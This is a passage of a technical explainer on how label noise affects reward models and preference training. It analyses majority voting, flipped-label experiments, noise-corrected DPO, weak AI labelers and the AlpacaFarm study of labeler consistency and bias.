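If three independent labelers are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in another 44.1%. With five such labelers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With 101 labelers who are each right only 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A learner that generalizes across similar pairs does something close to majority voting, even if no two people labeled the same pair.

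Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. They gave the models neither a board nor the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three strengths.

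The outcome depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its output. At temperature 1 the model picks each move with the probability it has estimated for that move, while near temperature 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player is equally likely to have supplied each move, a model that perfectly imitates the mixture can't beat the best player at temperature 1, because its average result equals the average of theirs. At low temperature it plays the most popular move, which can be better than following any one player.

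At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The gain came mostly from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonable moves and then blunder, with different players blundering in different positions.

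The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. In positions that came up often, stronger players chose from a narrower range of moves, so they may have shared more of their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated 1000 choose moves much as players rated 1500 do, only with more random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Alternatively, a small model playing without a board may be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever its training data. Three models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

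Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can surpass a single expert who usually gives the best answer and occasionally a random one, so variety between labelers isn't strictly necessary. A single AI labeler could therefore produce a learner better than itself, provided its mistakes are scattered at random across pairs.

In a follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on questions with known answers. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the experts' text. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers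 at temperature 1, it did little better than a single expert.

This result doesn't extend to preference labels that are 80% wrong. The simulated experts' false beliefs were spread over many wrong answers, so the right answer could be the most common even at 20%. A preference label has only one possible wrong answer, so if 80% of labels are wrong, the learner will learn the wrong answer.

Voting also helps less when labelers make the same mistakes. Suppose every labeler is wrong on the same 20% of pairs, perhaps because one response in each is false but sounds confident, and makes independent errors on 12.5% of the rest. Each labeler is right 70% of the time, as in the earlier example, but a majority vote of three is right only 76.6% of the time, and adding more labelers can't raise that above 80%. Abreu and colleagues also point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions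 about it, so a majority vote can't be relied on to remove them.

They found that a model could still outperform its experts if the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. Most of the text on each topic would then come from people who know it well, as most text on law comes from lawyers. This remedy is harder to apply to preference labelers, who usually judge whatever pairs they are given.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

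Im and Li measured the effect of random noise by flipping between 0% and 50% of the training labels for Llama 3.1 8B and testing the model on clean ones. In their datasets, the model chooses between two short answers about a statement. Accuracy held up until higher noise rates on a behavior whose two kinds of statement the model already represented very differently, and fell sooner on a behavior whose statements it represented more similarly. An instruction-tuned version of the same model was more robust than the base version, and a smaller model was less robust. The value of noisy labels therefore depends partly on what the model has learned before training on them.

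In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary reward modeling. They started with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compare two responses on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". For some share of the pairs, they replaced the human label with a level chosen uniformly at random. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B as a reward model on this data and scored it on two benchmarks that check whether it prefers the better response.

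| Labels replaced at random | Labels that now favor the wrong response | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | about 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | about 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | about 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | about 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The second column is lower than the first because a random label often happens to favor the right response or call the pair a tie. By the formula, making half the labels arbitrary is about as harmful as flipping 25% of them, which would make the dataset about as useful as a correctly labeled one a quarter of its size. Losing three quarters of the useful data lowered the reward model's score by 8.6 points on RewardBench and 2.5 on RM-Bench.

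Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In a separate test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by a single level, which never reverses a preference. RewardBench scores still ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, and the highest came from moving every label. At 50% noise, the reasoning score fell from 0.804 to 0.619 while the safety score barely changed, so more than half of the average loss came from reasoning.

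A much larger experiment suggests why losing much of the data can have little effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. They then had each small model pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt and scored the chosen response with the gold model. With noiseless labels, the largest improvement a reward model could deliver grew roughly as the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of labeled pairs.

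The improvement grows very slowly with the number of labels, *M*. At 33.6% random noise, 300,000 labels would be worth about 32,000 noiseless ones. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log *M*, that reduction in effective data would shrink it by only about 9%.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. The same pattern appeared, but the curve fit the results less tightly. For the smallest reward model, it explained 95% of the variation between training runs instead of 99%. But they drew the noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so the errors were concentrated on pairs the gold model scored almost equally. Such errors do less harm than flips spread evenly over all pairs, so the result is only indirect evidence about random noise.

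### Why some policies look sensitive to noise

Gao and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion. They trained T5-Large, a small language model, with DPO on summaries and helpful dialogue. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true labels and corrupted them at rates from 5% to 50% before training. They then used the gold model to measure each policy's win rate over the SFT model it started from.

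At noise rates below 30%, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still won more than half the time at 45% noise, but at 50% it became worse than the SFT model.

These results are consistent with the reward-model experiments. For a dataset of fixed size, the formula gives the share of labels that remain useful as (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the noise rate. That share is 64% at a noise rate of 10%, 16% at 30%, 4% at 40% and zero at 50%. Because performance rises slowly with data, the first losses barely lower it, but by 40% so little useful data remains that further losses have a visible effect. Performance is therefore robust to noise on the early, flatter part of the curve and sensitive to it on the later, steeper part. The estimated noise rate for HH-RLHF, about 25%, lies on the flatter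 part, while the rates of 15–42% that Gao and colleagues collected for AI labels extend well into the steep part.

They also tried two standard ways to keep a model from fitting its labels too closely: a larger β in the DPO loss, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A larger β didn't reliably help and sometimes hurt, and more dropout made the policies significantly worse.

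### Correcting the loss for a known noise rate

If developers know the noise rate, they can adjust the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. Natarajan and colleagues showed that this is possible for any loss. For DPO, let *z* stand for the quantity inside the loss, β[*h*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) − *h*(*y*<sub>l</sub>)], which is positive when the policy agrees with the label. The ordinary loss is ℓ(*z*) = −log σ(*z*), and the corrected loss is

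$$\tilde{\ell}(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The term ℓ(−*z*) is what the policy's loss would be if the label were reversed. This version is called robust DPO.

Take a noise rate of 25% and a pair on which the policy favors the truly better response by *z* = 1. The ordinary loss is 0.313 if the label is right and 1.313 if it is wrong. The corrected loss is

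- 1.5 × 0.313 − 0.5 × 1.313 = −0.187 if the label is right
- 1.5 × 1.313 − 0.5 × 0.313 = 1.813 if the label is wrong

Three labels in four are right, so the average loss is 0.75 × (−0.187) + 0.25 × 1.813 = 0.313, the same as the loss a correct label would give.

The correction removes the shrinkage that noise causes in the scores but can't restore lost information. In the example, the gap between the losses for a right and a wrong label doubles from 1 to 2, so the training signal varies more. Averaging out twice the variation takes four times as many labels, the same multiple as before.

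Developers rarely know the noise rate, and if they overestimate it, the correction exaggerates the gaps between responses. The corrected loss also has no lower limit, so a policy that memorizes its labels can keep lowering it by growing more confident. Developers therefore still need to prevent memorization, for example by stopping training early.

The measured benefit of such corrections is modest. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) flipped training labels in three datasets and compared ordinary training with 15 existing methods for handling noise. The labels rated single responses as good or bad, and the chance of a flip varied between examples. Ordinary training had the largest squared error on all three datasets. F-correction, a standard method that estimates the flip rates and adjusts the loss, reduced the error from 0.083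 to 0.080 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.117 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.083 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A new method that leaves out suspicious examples reduced the errors further, to 0.063, 0.107 and 0.057.

Squared error may overstate how much these methods improve a policy. Under 25% random noise, a learner with unlimited data would estimate a 75% chance that a clearly good response is good. Its squared error on that response would be 0.0625, but it would still rank the response above every bad one. A correction can remove that error without changing which of two responses ranks higher.

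Pan and colleagues also trained policies with some of the reward models and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to judge how safe the policies' responses were. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.727 for safety with ordinary training. The score rose to 0.730 with CSGN, the statistical method with the lowest error on all three datasets, and to 0.745 with the method that leaves out suspicious examples.

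## Structured noise: errors that depend on the pair

Labelers find some pairs much harder than others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, a user asks to reschedule for 10 AM and one response changes the time to 2 PM, so almost any labeler will choose the other response. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and careful people may disagree about which is better.

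Label noise is structured when the chance of an error depends on the pair. Errors can be more common on close pairs, where the responses are nearly equal in quality and a wrong choice does little harm. They can also depend on a feature of the responses, such as length or a confident tone. If the feature makes most labels wrong on some recognizable kind of pair, the error is systematic, and collecting more labels only repeats it.

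Two labelers with the same noise rate can have very different effects on a model trained on their labels. Suppose half of all pairs are close. A hesitant labeler is always right on clear pairs and makes random mistakes on 40% of close ones. A length-biased labeler is wrong whenever the worse response is much longer, which happens on 20% of pairs. Both get 20% of their labels wrong. With enough labels from the hesitant labeler, a model can learn the right answer for every pair, because most labels on close pairs are still correct. If it trains on the length-biased labeler's labels, it learns to get those 20% of pairs wrong.

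### What theory guarantees

The formula for random noise still applies to each pair separately. If pair *i* has noise rate ε<sub>i</sub>, noise multiplies the majority's margin on that pair by 1 − 2ε<sub>i</sub>, so as long as every ε<sub>i</sub> is below one half, noise doesn't change which answer has the majority on any pair. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove more generally that, under this condition, the rule that best predicts the noisy labels also best predicts the clean ones. They assume that the noise rate on an example doesn't depend on which answer is right. Their guarantee weakens as the worst noise rate rises. If that rate is 40%, a learner's avoidable error on clean labels can be up to five times its avoidable error on noisy ones.

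Noise that varies between pairs can still distort how clear each preference looks. Suppose 90% of careful people prefer one response in a pair and the noise rate is 40%, so only 58% of the noisy labels favor that response. On another pair, 70% prefer one response and the noise rate is 10%, so 66% of the labels favor it. The clearer preference now looks weaker. Menon and colleagues show that this can't happen if noise is highest on the most uncertain examples and falls steadily as the answer becomes clearer. Errors on close pairs are therefore less harmful, both because the responses differ little and because the noise keeps preferences in the right order of strength.

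They also tested this kind of noise on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels more often on digits that were harder to tell apart. With 30% of the training labels flipped, two simple classifiers still correctly classified 94.5% and 95.7% of clean test images.

The guarantee fails on pairs where the most common label is wrong. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of the true majority remains on each example after noise is added. For two possible answers, the measure is (*q* − ½)/(*p* − ½), where *p* and *q* are the first answer's share of labels before and after the noise. It is set to zero if the noise flips the majority. If the measure is zero on 10% of pairs, a learner that ignores the noise can have up to 10 percentage points of error that more labels won't remove. No method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee less than 5 points,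 which is the error that random guessing on those pairs would give.

The share of examples in this position can be small even when the noise rate is high. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of small images that people sorted into ten categories, about 40% of the labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the usual label is wrong on at most 4% of the images. They trained a simple classifier on these labels with no correction for noise, and it got 95.7% of test images right. The same noise rate does more harm in preference labels, because they have only one possible wrong answer.

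Noisy labels alone don't show which pairs are mislabeled. Suppose 60% of labels favor the longer response. People may prefer longer responses, or they may prefer shorter ones and the labeler may be biased towards length. The labels would look the same in both cases, but the correct preferences would be opposite. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that when errors can depend on both the example and its true label, some error proportional to the noise rate can remain however many noisy labels a learner has. Removing that error requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the noise.

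A few clean labels can help a lot. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training data clean and added simulated noise to the rest, with a different flip rate for each example. On the HelpSteer dataset, a reward model trained without any correction predicted clean ratings worse than guessing their average. Correcting for a single noise rate let the model explain 10% of the variation in the ratings, and estimating a separate rate for each example raised this to 34%. These labels rated single responses rather than pairs, and real noise may be harder to estimate than simulated noise.

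### A labeler that always gives the same answer

These results don't directly explain how a learner could overcome an AI labeler's mistakes. If a language model judges the same pair twice, with the same prompt and no random sampling, it gives the same answer, so repeated labels add no information. Its noise rate on that pair is therefore either 0 or 1, and the factor 1 − 2ε<sub>i</sub> is 1 where the labeler is right and −1 where it is wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, there is no signal on any pair the labeler gets wrong.

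Mistakes can still cancel across different pairs if the learner treats those pairs alike. Suppose one response in each of many pairs contains a factual error, and the labeler misses 30% of these errors because of odd details in the wording. A learner that doesn't pick up on those details will learn to prefer accuracy, because 70% of the labels favor the accurate response. But if the labeler misses an error whenever the false response is longer, the learner can pick up that rule instead. The labeler could be wrong on the same number of pairs in both cases, but its mistakes act like random noise only if the learner doesn't learn the pattern behind them.

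A large student can usually represent any rule that a small labeler follows, so it may learn the pattern in the labeler's errors. Experiments are needed to find out where AI labelers make mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do.

### A labeler with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They split about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF in half and trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on one half with its human labels. The small model then labeled the other half by choosing the response in each pair that its DPO training had made relatively more likely, as measured by *h(y)*. Its choices matched the human labels on 60.6% of pairs.

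Next, they trained a student ten times larger, OPT-1.3B, on these labels, using SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO on the pairs. They trained another student the same way on the same pairs with the original human labels. For a further comparison, they flipped 39.4% of the human labels at random, so that these also matched the originals on 60.6% of pairs. They also trained students on only the matching or only the contradicting labels. A gold reward model scored the students' responses to test prompts. OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2 before this training.

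| Training labels | All pairs | Only labels that match the human ones | Only labels that contradict the human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.63 | – | – |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 4.78 | 4.01 |
| Human, with 39.4% flipped at random | 3.91 | 4.57 | 1.53 |

The small model's labels and the randomly flipped labels disagree with human labels equally often, yet the students trained on them differ in score by 0.93. So the small model's mistakes must be much less harmful than random ones.

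More surprisingly, a student improved by 1.8 points even though every label it was trained on contradicted the human one. On these pairs, the gold model gave the responses OPT-125M chose an average score of 5.17 and the ones it rejected 5.53, so the chosen responses were slightly worse on average. The gain probably came from SFT, since copying responses that average 5.17 should help a model that starts at 2.2. With randomly flipped labels, the student copied responses that averaged about 4.2, DPO then pushed it away from responses that averaged about 5.8, and it ended up worse than the untrained model.

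### Why the mistakes did so little harm

We can use the gold model's scores to measure how serious each set of mistakes is. The table shows the average scores of the responses that OPT-125M chose and rejected.

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M agrees with people | 60.6% | 5.93 | 3.66 | 2.27 |
| OPT-125M disagrees with people | 39.4% | 5.17 | 5.53 | −0.36 |

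When the small model and people agreed, the chosen response was usually much better than the other. When they disagreed, the responses were almost equal. For human labels the gap on the second row is +0.36, because people chose the other response. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses is then

- Human labels: 0.606 × 2.27 + 0.394 × 0.36 = 1.52
- OPT-125M labels: 0.606 × 2.27 − 0.394 × 0.36 = 1.23
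- Human labels with 39.4% flipped at random: (1 − 2 × 0.394) × 1.52 = 0.32

The small model's labels disagree with the human labels on 39.4% of pairs but keep 81% of the gap in the human labels, while the randomly flipped labels keep 21%. Randomly flipping only about 10% of the human labels would reduce the gap by about as much as the small model did.

The agreement rate also makes OPT-125M look less accurate than it is, because human labels contain mistakes too. On the pairs where OPT-125M and the human labels disagreed, the gold model agreed with OPT-125M 44.3% of the time. In one such pair, a user had asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. OPT-125M chose a response that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the human labeler chose one that only asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients. When the two labels agree, both are right or both are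 wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the disagreements. If the gold model is right, the human labels are more accurate by only about 4.5 percentage points (39.4% × (55.7% − 44.3%)).

A separate check with GPT-4 supports the idea that these pairs are close. Tao and Li had it judge 100 pairs where OPT-125M and people agreed and 100 where they disagreed, ten times each. On average, 84% of the ten judgments favored the same response when OPT-125M and people agreed, and 66% did when they disagreed. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the more common side comes up about 62% of the time on average, so GPT-4 was close to guessing on the pairs where they disagreed.

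These gaps explain why the small model's labels worked better than random flips, but not why they would work better than human labels, which have the larger gap.

In the table of student scores, the student trained only on human labels that matched OPT-125M's scored 4.78. A student trained on an equally large random sample of the human labels scored 4.57, and one trained on all of them scored 4.63. Agreement with a second labeler may therefore pick out pairs on which the human label is reliable.

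*Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) gives a theoretical reason why such filtering can work. If every remaining label matches what the best possible classifier would give, and the remaining examples still cover every kind of input, a suitable learner converges to that classifier as the data grows. Agreement between two labelers doesn't guarantee that a label matches, because both may make the same mistake.

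Filtering can't be the whole explanation, because the student that scored 4.84 trained on all of OPT-125M's labels, including those that differed from the human labels. Relabeling with a trained model may also average out one-off human mistakes, as self-distillation does by training a model on its own predictions. But it is unclear whether the advantage is real.

### How strong is the evidence for a win?

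Tao and Li compared the small labeler's labels with human labels by training four sizes of OPT student and three other models on HH-RLHF, and four sizes of OPT student on Reddit summaries. Students trained on the small labeler's labels had higher gold scores in all 11 cases. This is better evidence than any single result, but the cases aren't independent, because on each dataset the students' training labels overlapped and the same gold model scored every student. If that gold model happens to prefer the same kinds of responses as the small labeler, its scores will favor every student trained on those labels.

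The same advantage didn't appear when GPT-4 compared responses from the two kinds of student on 100 prompts. The small labeler's student won about half the time for each of the five models tested. This looks more like a tie than a win, but a test with so few prompts could miss a real difference of several points.

Tao and Li also repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five random splits of the data. The average scores were 4.81 for the small model's labels and 4.67 for human labels, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. A standard *t*-test divides the difference by its estimated error:

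$$t = \frac{4.81 - 4.67}{\sqrt{0.12/5 + 0.14/5}} \approx 0.6$$

With five runs of each kind, *t* would have to be about 2.3 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the reported variances are really standard deviations, *t* is about 1.7, which is still too low. Comparing the two students within each split might give a clearer answer, but that requires the individual scores.

Another experiment shows how unstable the scores are. Tao and Li varied the share of data used to train the labeler, which left different amounts for the students. The student scored 4.37 with human labels on 15/16 of the data and 4.63 with human labels on half of it. More labels of the same quality shouldn't make a student worse, so a difference of 0.2 between two single runs is weak evidence that one student is better.

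The experiment compares human labels used directly with human labels that a small model has generalized to new pairs. The small model, OPT-125M, had learned from about 50,000 human labels, as many as the competing student used. When the labeler learned from human labels on only 1/16 of the data, its student scored 4.31 against 4.37. GPT-4 labeled pairs from a prompt, without training on these human labels, and its student scored 4.52, slightly below the one trained on human labels.

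Tao and Li's experiment therefore supports a claim of near parity, which is still striking for a labeler this small. The comparison with random flips explains much of this result. The lead of 0.93 over them is several times larger than the differences between runs.

### Giving confident labels more weight

If a labeler's mistakes gather on close pairs, a learner may do better by paying less attention to those pairs. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested this idea. Their labelers were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5 0.5B. They gave each model a single-number output, as in a reward model, and usually trained it on 30% of the human labels. It then labeled the remaining pairs, choosing the response with the higher score *r*. For each pair, they also calculated a confidence weight:

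$$C = 2\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - 1$$

They multiplied the student's usual loss on the pair by *C*. If the labeler gives both responses the same score, *C* is 0 and the pair doesn't affect the student's training. *C* is 0.46 when the scores differ by 1, and 0.91 when they differ by 3.

If the labeler's probabilities are accurate, its chance of being wrong on the pair is ε = 1 − σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)). The weight *C* equals 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which noise shrinks a majority, so each label counts in proportion to how much signal it should contain. This differs slightly from training on soft labels, as Lee and colleagues did. A 50–50 soft label teaches the student that the two responses are equally good, whereas a weight of zero teaches it nothing about them.

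Afzali and colleagues measured how often a gold reward model scored the trained student's response above its SFT model's. The table gives averages over four student sizes, all trained with DPO. In each row, the human and AI labels cover the same pairs. "Plain AI labels" come from their re-creation of Tao and Li's method.

| Dataset and students | Human labels | Plain AI labels | Confidence-weighted AI labels |
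|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, OPT | 59.9% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5 | 67.3% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| Reddit summaries, OPT | 55.2% | 50.0% | 58.2% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 | 58.1% | 58.7% | 63.4% |

Plain AI labels didn't reliably beat human labels. They were about a point ahead in three of the four rows and five points behind in the other. Confidence-weighted AI labels were three to six points ahead in all four. The pattern was similar when Afzali and colleagues trained the largest students with DPO, IPO and robust DPO on the same two datasets. Plain AI labels won six of the 12 comparisons with human labels and lost six, while weighted AI labels won 11.

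The paper's most striking claim is that AI labels from a labeler that has seen only 20% of the human labels can train a better student than the full set of human labels. The student trained on these AI labels, which were weighted, scored 70.3%, and the one trained on every human label scored 69.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a gap of 0.6 points is far too small to show that the AI labels were better. In another test, the labeler saw 30% of the human labels. On HH-RLHF, an OPT-1.3B student did 2.0 points worse with the weighted AI labels than with all the human labels, while a Qwen2.5 7B student did 2.5 points better.

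Results also vary widely for what appears to be the same setup. OPT-1.3B, trained on human labels from HH-RLHF, scored 64.4% in one experiment and 71.5% in another. The weighted AI labels gave 69.9%, which is 5.5 points better than the first human-label result and 1.6 points worse than the second.

The re-created version of Tao and Li's labeler agreed with people on only 52.1% of HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 60.6% in the original experiment and 63.8% for Afzali and colleagues' own version of OPT-125M. The columns for plain and weighted AI labels therefore differ in labeler quality as well as weighting. Oddly, labels this close to random produced students that did slightly better than those trained on human labels. This measure may be a poor guide to label quality. Each student's SFT model was trained on responses its own labeler chose, so some students may have had a weaker starting model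 to beat than others.

A better test of confidence keeps the labeler fixed. Afzali and colleagues trained students on all of their new labeler's choices, then on only the 30% with the highest confidence. The smaller set raised the average score from 66.7% to 70.0% for OPT-1.3B and from 60.8% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. Students trained on human labels in the same experiment scored 65.7% and 60.4%. The gain from discarding the other 70% of the new labeler's choices fits the idea that labels on close pairs add little except noise.

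Afzali and colleagues gave confidence weights to AI labels but not to human ones. If the weighting works by concentrating training on clear pairs, it might help human labels just as much. Tao and Li's result for human labels that OPT-125M agreed with suggests that it could. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the advantage comes from the choice of pairs rather than from the AI labels.

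Confidence weighting also depends on the labeler being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which can fail on unfamiliar pairs. When the labeler judged new responses that the student wrote during training, the student scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF, even with the weights. With a separate, ready-made reward model as the labeler, it scored 85.3%.

Errors tied to a feature are harder to catch, because a labeler can be very confident about them. Afzali and colleagues trained a labeler on helpfulness data mixed with some examples whose labels were flipped to favor harmful responses. As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the student's harmlessness score fell from 70.1% to 62.2% with plain labels and by less, from 69.3% to 65.1%, with weighted ones.

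## Consistency against correctness in human and AI labelers

Crowdworkers often disagree about the same pair of responses. A language model given the same pair several times usually repeats its answer, whether or not the answer is right. A labeler's rate of agreement with reference labels can't distinguish these two kinds of unreliability, because a labeler whose answers vary and one that repeats the same errors can have the same rate.

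Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds for people and for GPT-4 in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator in which language models stand in for human labelers so that researchers can test training methods cheaply. To check how realistic the simulator was, they also collected human labels and had people judge some of the trained policies.

### Two measurements from repeated labels

Labeler variance measures how inconsistent a source's labels are. For sets of four labels that one source gives the same pair, it is the share of cases in which a held-out label differs from the majority of the other three. When the source is a crowd, this captures both people changing their minds and differences in taste between people.

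Labeler bias is the share of pairs on which the majority of four labels from a source differs from the reference, the majority of four human labels.

Suppose three of four people prefer the first response in a pair, while GPT-4 picks the second all four times. On this pair, the variance is 0.25 for people and 0 for GPT-4, but GPT-4's bias is 1. Dubois and colleagues reported these averages:

| Source of labels | Variance | Bias |
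|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 0 by definition |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Pool of 13 prompts for three models | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The same pool with 25% of labels flipped at random | 0.43 | 0.35 |

The GPT-4 prompt ran at temperature 0, so its remaining variance probably came from the random order of the two responses. Random flips can't make a labeler less biased, so the drop from 0.38 to 0.35 in the last two rows gives an idea of the measurement error.

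A single GPT-4 label matched the majority label of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person's label matched it 66% of the time. The team reports the same 65% for the pool of 13 prompts and 68% for its best single prompt. Although GPT-4 and the crowdworker have similar agreement rates, their mismatches have different causes. The crowdworker's come from variation in people's choices, while most of GPT-4's extra mismatches occur because its usual choice differs from theirs.

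Both measurements are too high if read as error rates, because the majority of three or four people often differs by chance from the usual human choice. If each person departs from that choice at the same rate on every pair, a variance of 0.35 corresponds to a rate of about 27%. GPT-4's variance of 0.10 corresponds to departing from its own usual choice about 8% of the time. Two separate panels of four people would reach different majorities on 29% of pairs, even with no bias between them. After allowing for this, GPT-4's usual choice differs from people's usual choice on roughly 23% of pairs, not 33%. These estimates also predict that a single GPT-4 label would match the majority of three people 65% of the time, which is the observed rate.

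### Human labels still trained the best policy

The training experiment started from LLaMA 7B after supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. This model wrote two responses to each of 10,000 new instructions, and each source labeled the pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels and then trained a policy against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. People then compared each policy's responses to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model.

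| Labels used for training | Win rate against Davinci003, judged by people |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (the SFT model) | 44% |
| Pool of 13 prompts with 25% of labels flipped | 43% |

GPT-4's consistent labels produced a better policy than the noisy simulated labels, which produced no improvement. Human labels produced the best policy of the three, although their variance was more than three times GPT-4's. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The win rates for human and GPT-4 labels therefore differ by about two standard errors, and those for GPT-4 and the noisy simulated labels by about three. Each win rate also comes from a single policy.

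The comparison between GPT-4 and the noisy pool doesn't isolate the effect of flipping labels. Eight of the pool's 13 prompts used ChatGPT or Davinci003, which are weaker judges, and two of its GPT-4 prompts asked for longer or shorter responses. A policy trained on GPT-4's labels with 25% flipped would have been a cleaner test, but human evaluators didn't judge such a policy.

Labeler variance also affected how long training kept improving the policy. With labels from humans or the noisy pool, the win rate rose as the policy earned higher scores from its reward model, then fell, a pattern called over-optimization. With GPT-4's labels, the win rate kept rising throughout the range tested. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a reward model with more errors for the policy to exploit.

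They tested this by training reward models on labels from GPT-4 and from the pool, with and without flips, and using each reward model to pick the best of *n* responses. Without flips, increasing *n* kept improving the result for both sources. Flipping 25% of the labels eventually reversed the improvement, but flipping 17.5% did not. Random noise therefore mattered more than the variety of labelers.

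The same GPT-4 prompt that produced the labels also judged the policies trained on them, which weakens this evidence for GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 overrated long responses, it would have kept giving the policy higher scores for writing them. People judged only one of these policies, after 30 steps of PPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have seen a decline later in training.

### A labeler that favors length

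A simple model shows why consistent labels can be better in a small dataset and worse in a large one. Suppose the two responses in a pair differ in quality by *q* and in length by *l*, where *q* and *l* are independent standard normal variables. People choose the higher-quality response, but 35% of their labels flip at random. The AI chooses by *q* + *l*/2, so length counts half as much as quality, and 10% of its labels flip at random. These flip rates are AlpacaFarm's variances, used without adjustment.

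For averaging out noise, one AI label is worth about seven human labels, since the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)²:

$$\frac{(1-2\times 0.10)^2}{(1-2\times 0.35)^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.09} \approx 7.1$$

But the AI chooses wrongly whenever a difference in length outweighs an opposite difference in quality. Without any flips, it is right on this share of pairs:

$$1 - \frac{\arctan(1/2)}{\pi} \approx 85\%$$

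More labels don't raise this figure.

Now give the learner something to work out. Besides quality and length, the responses differ in 98 features that don't matter, so the learner has to discover which of 100 features people care about. For each feature, it averages how much more of it the chosen responses have than the rejected ones, and it uses these averages as weights. With *n* labels, its accuracy is approximately

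$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{c\,s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 99/n}}\right), \qquad s = (1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}$$

Here *s* is the strength of the signal in each label and 99/*n* is the noise from the other features. The constant *c* is 1 for human labels and 0.894 for AI labels, whose signal points partly towards length.

| Number of labels | Accuracy from human labels | Accuracy from AI labels |
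|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 70.7% | 79.6% |
| 5,000 | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| 10,000 | 87.5% | 84.5% |
| 100,000 | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85.2% |

Models trained on AI labels outperform models trained on human labels up to about 5,700 labels, after which human labels produce better models. A single AI label is more likely to be right than a single human label at every size (78% against 65%), so developers can't decide which labels to train on from label accuracy alone.

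The position of the crossing point depends heavily on the assumptions:

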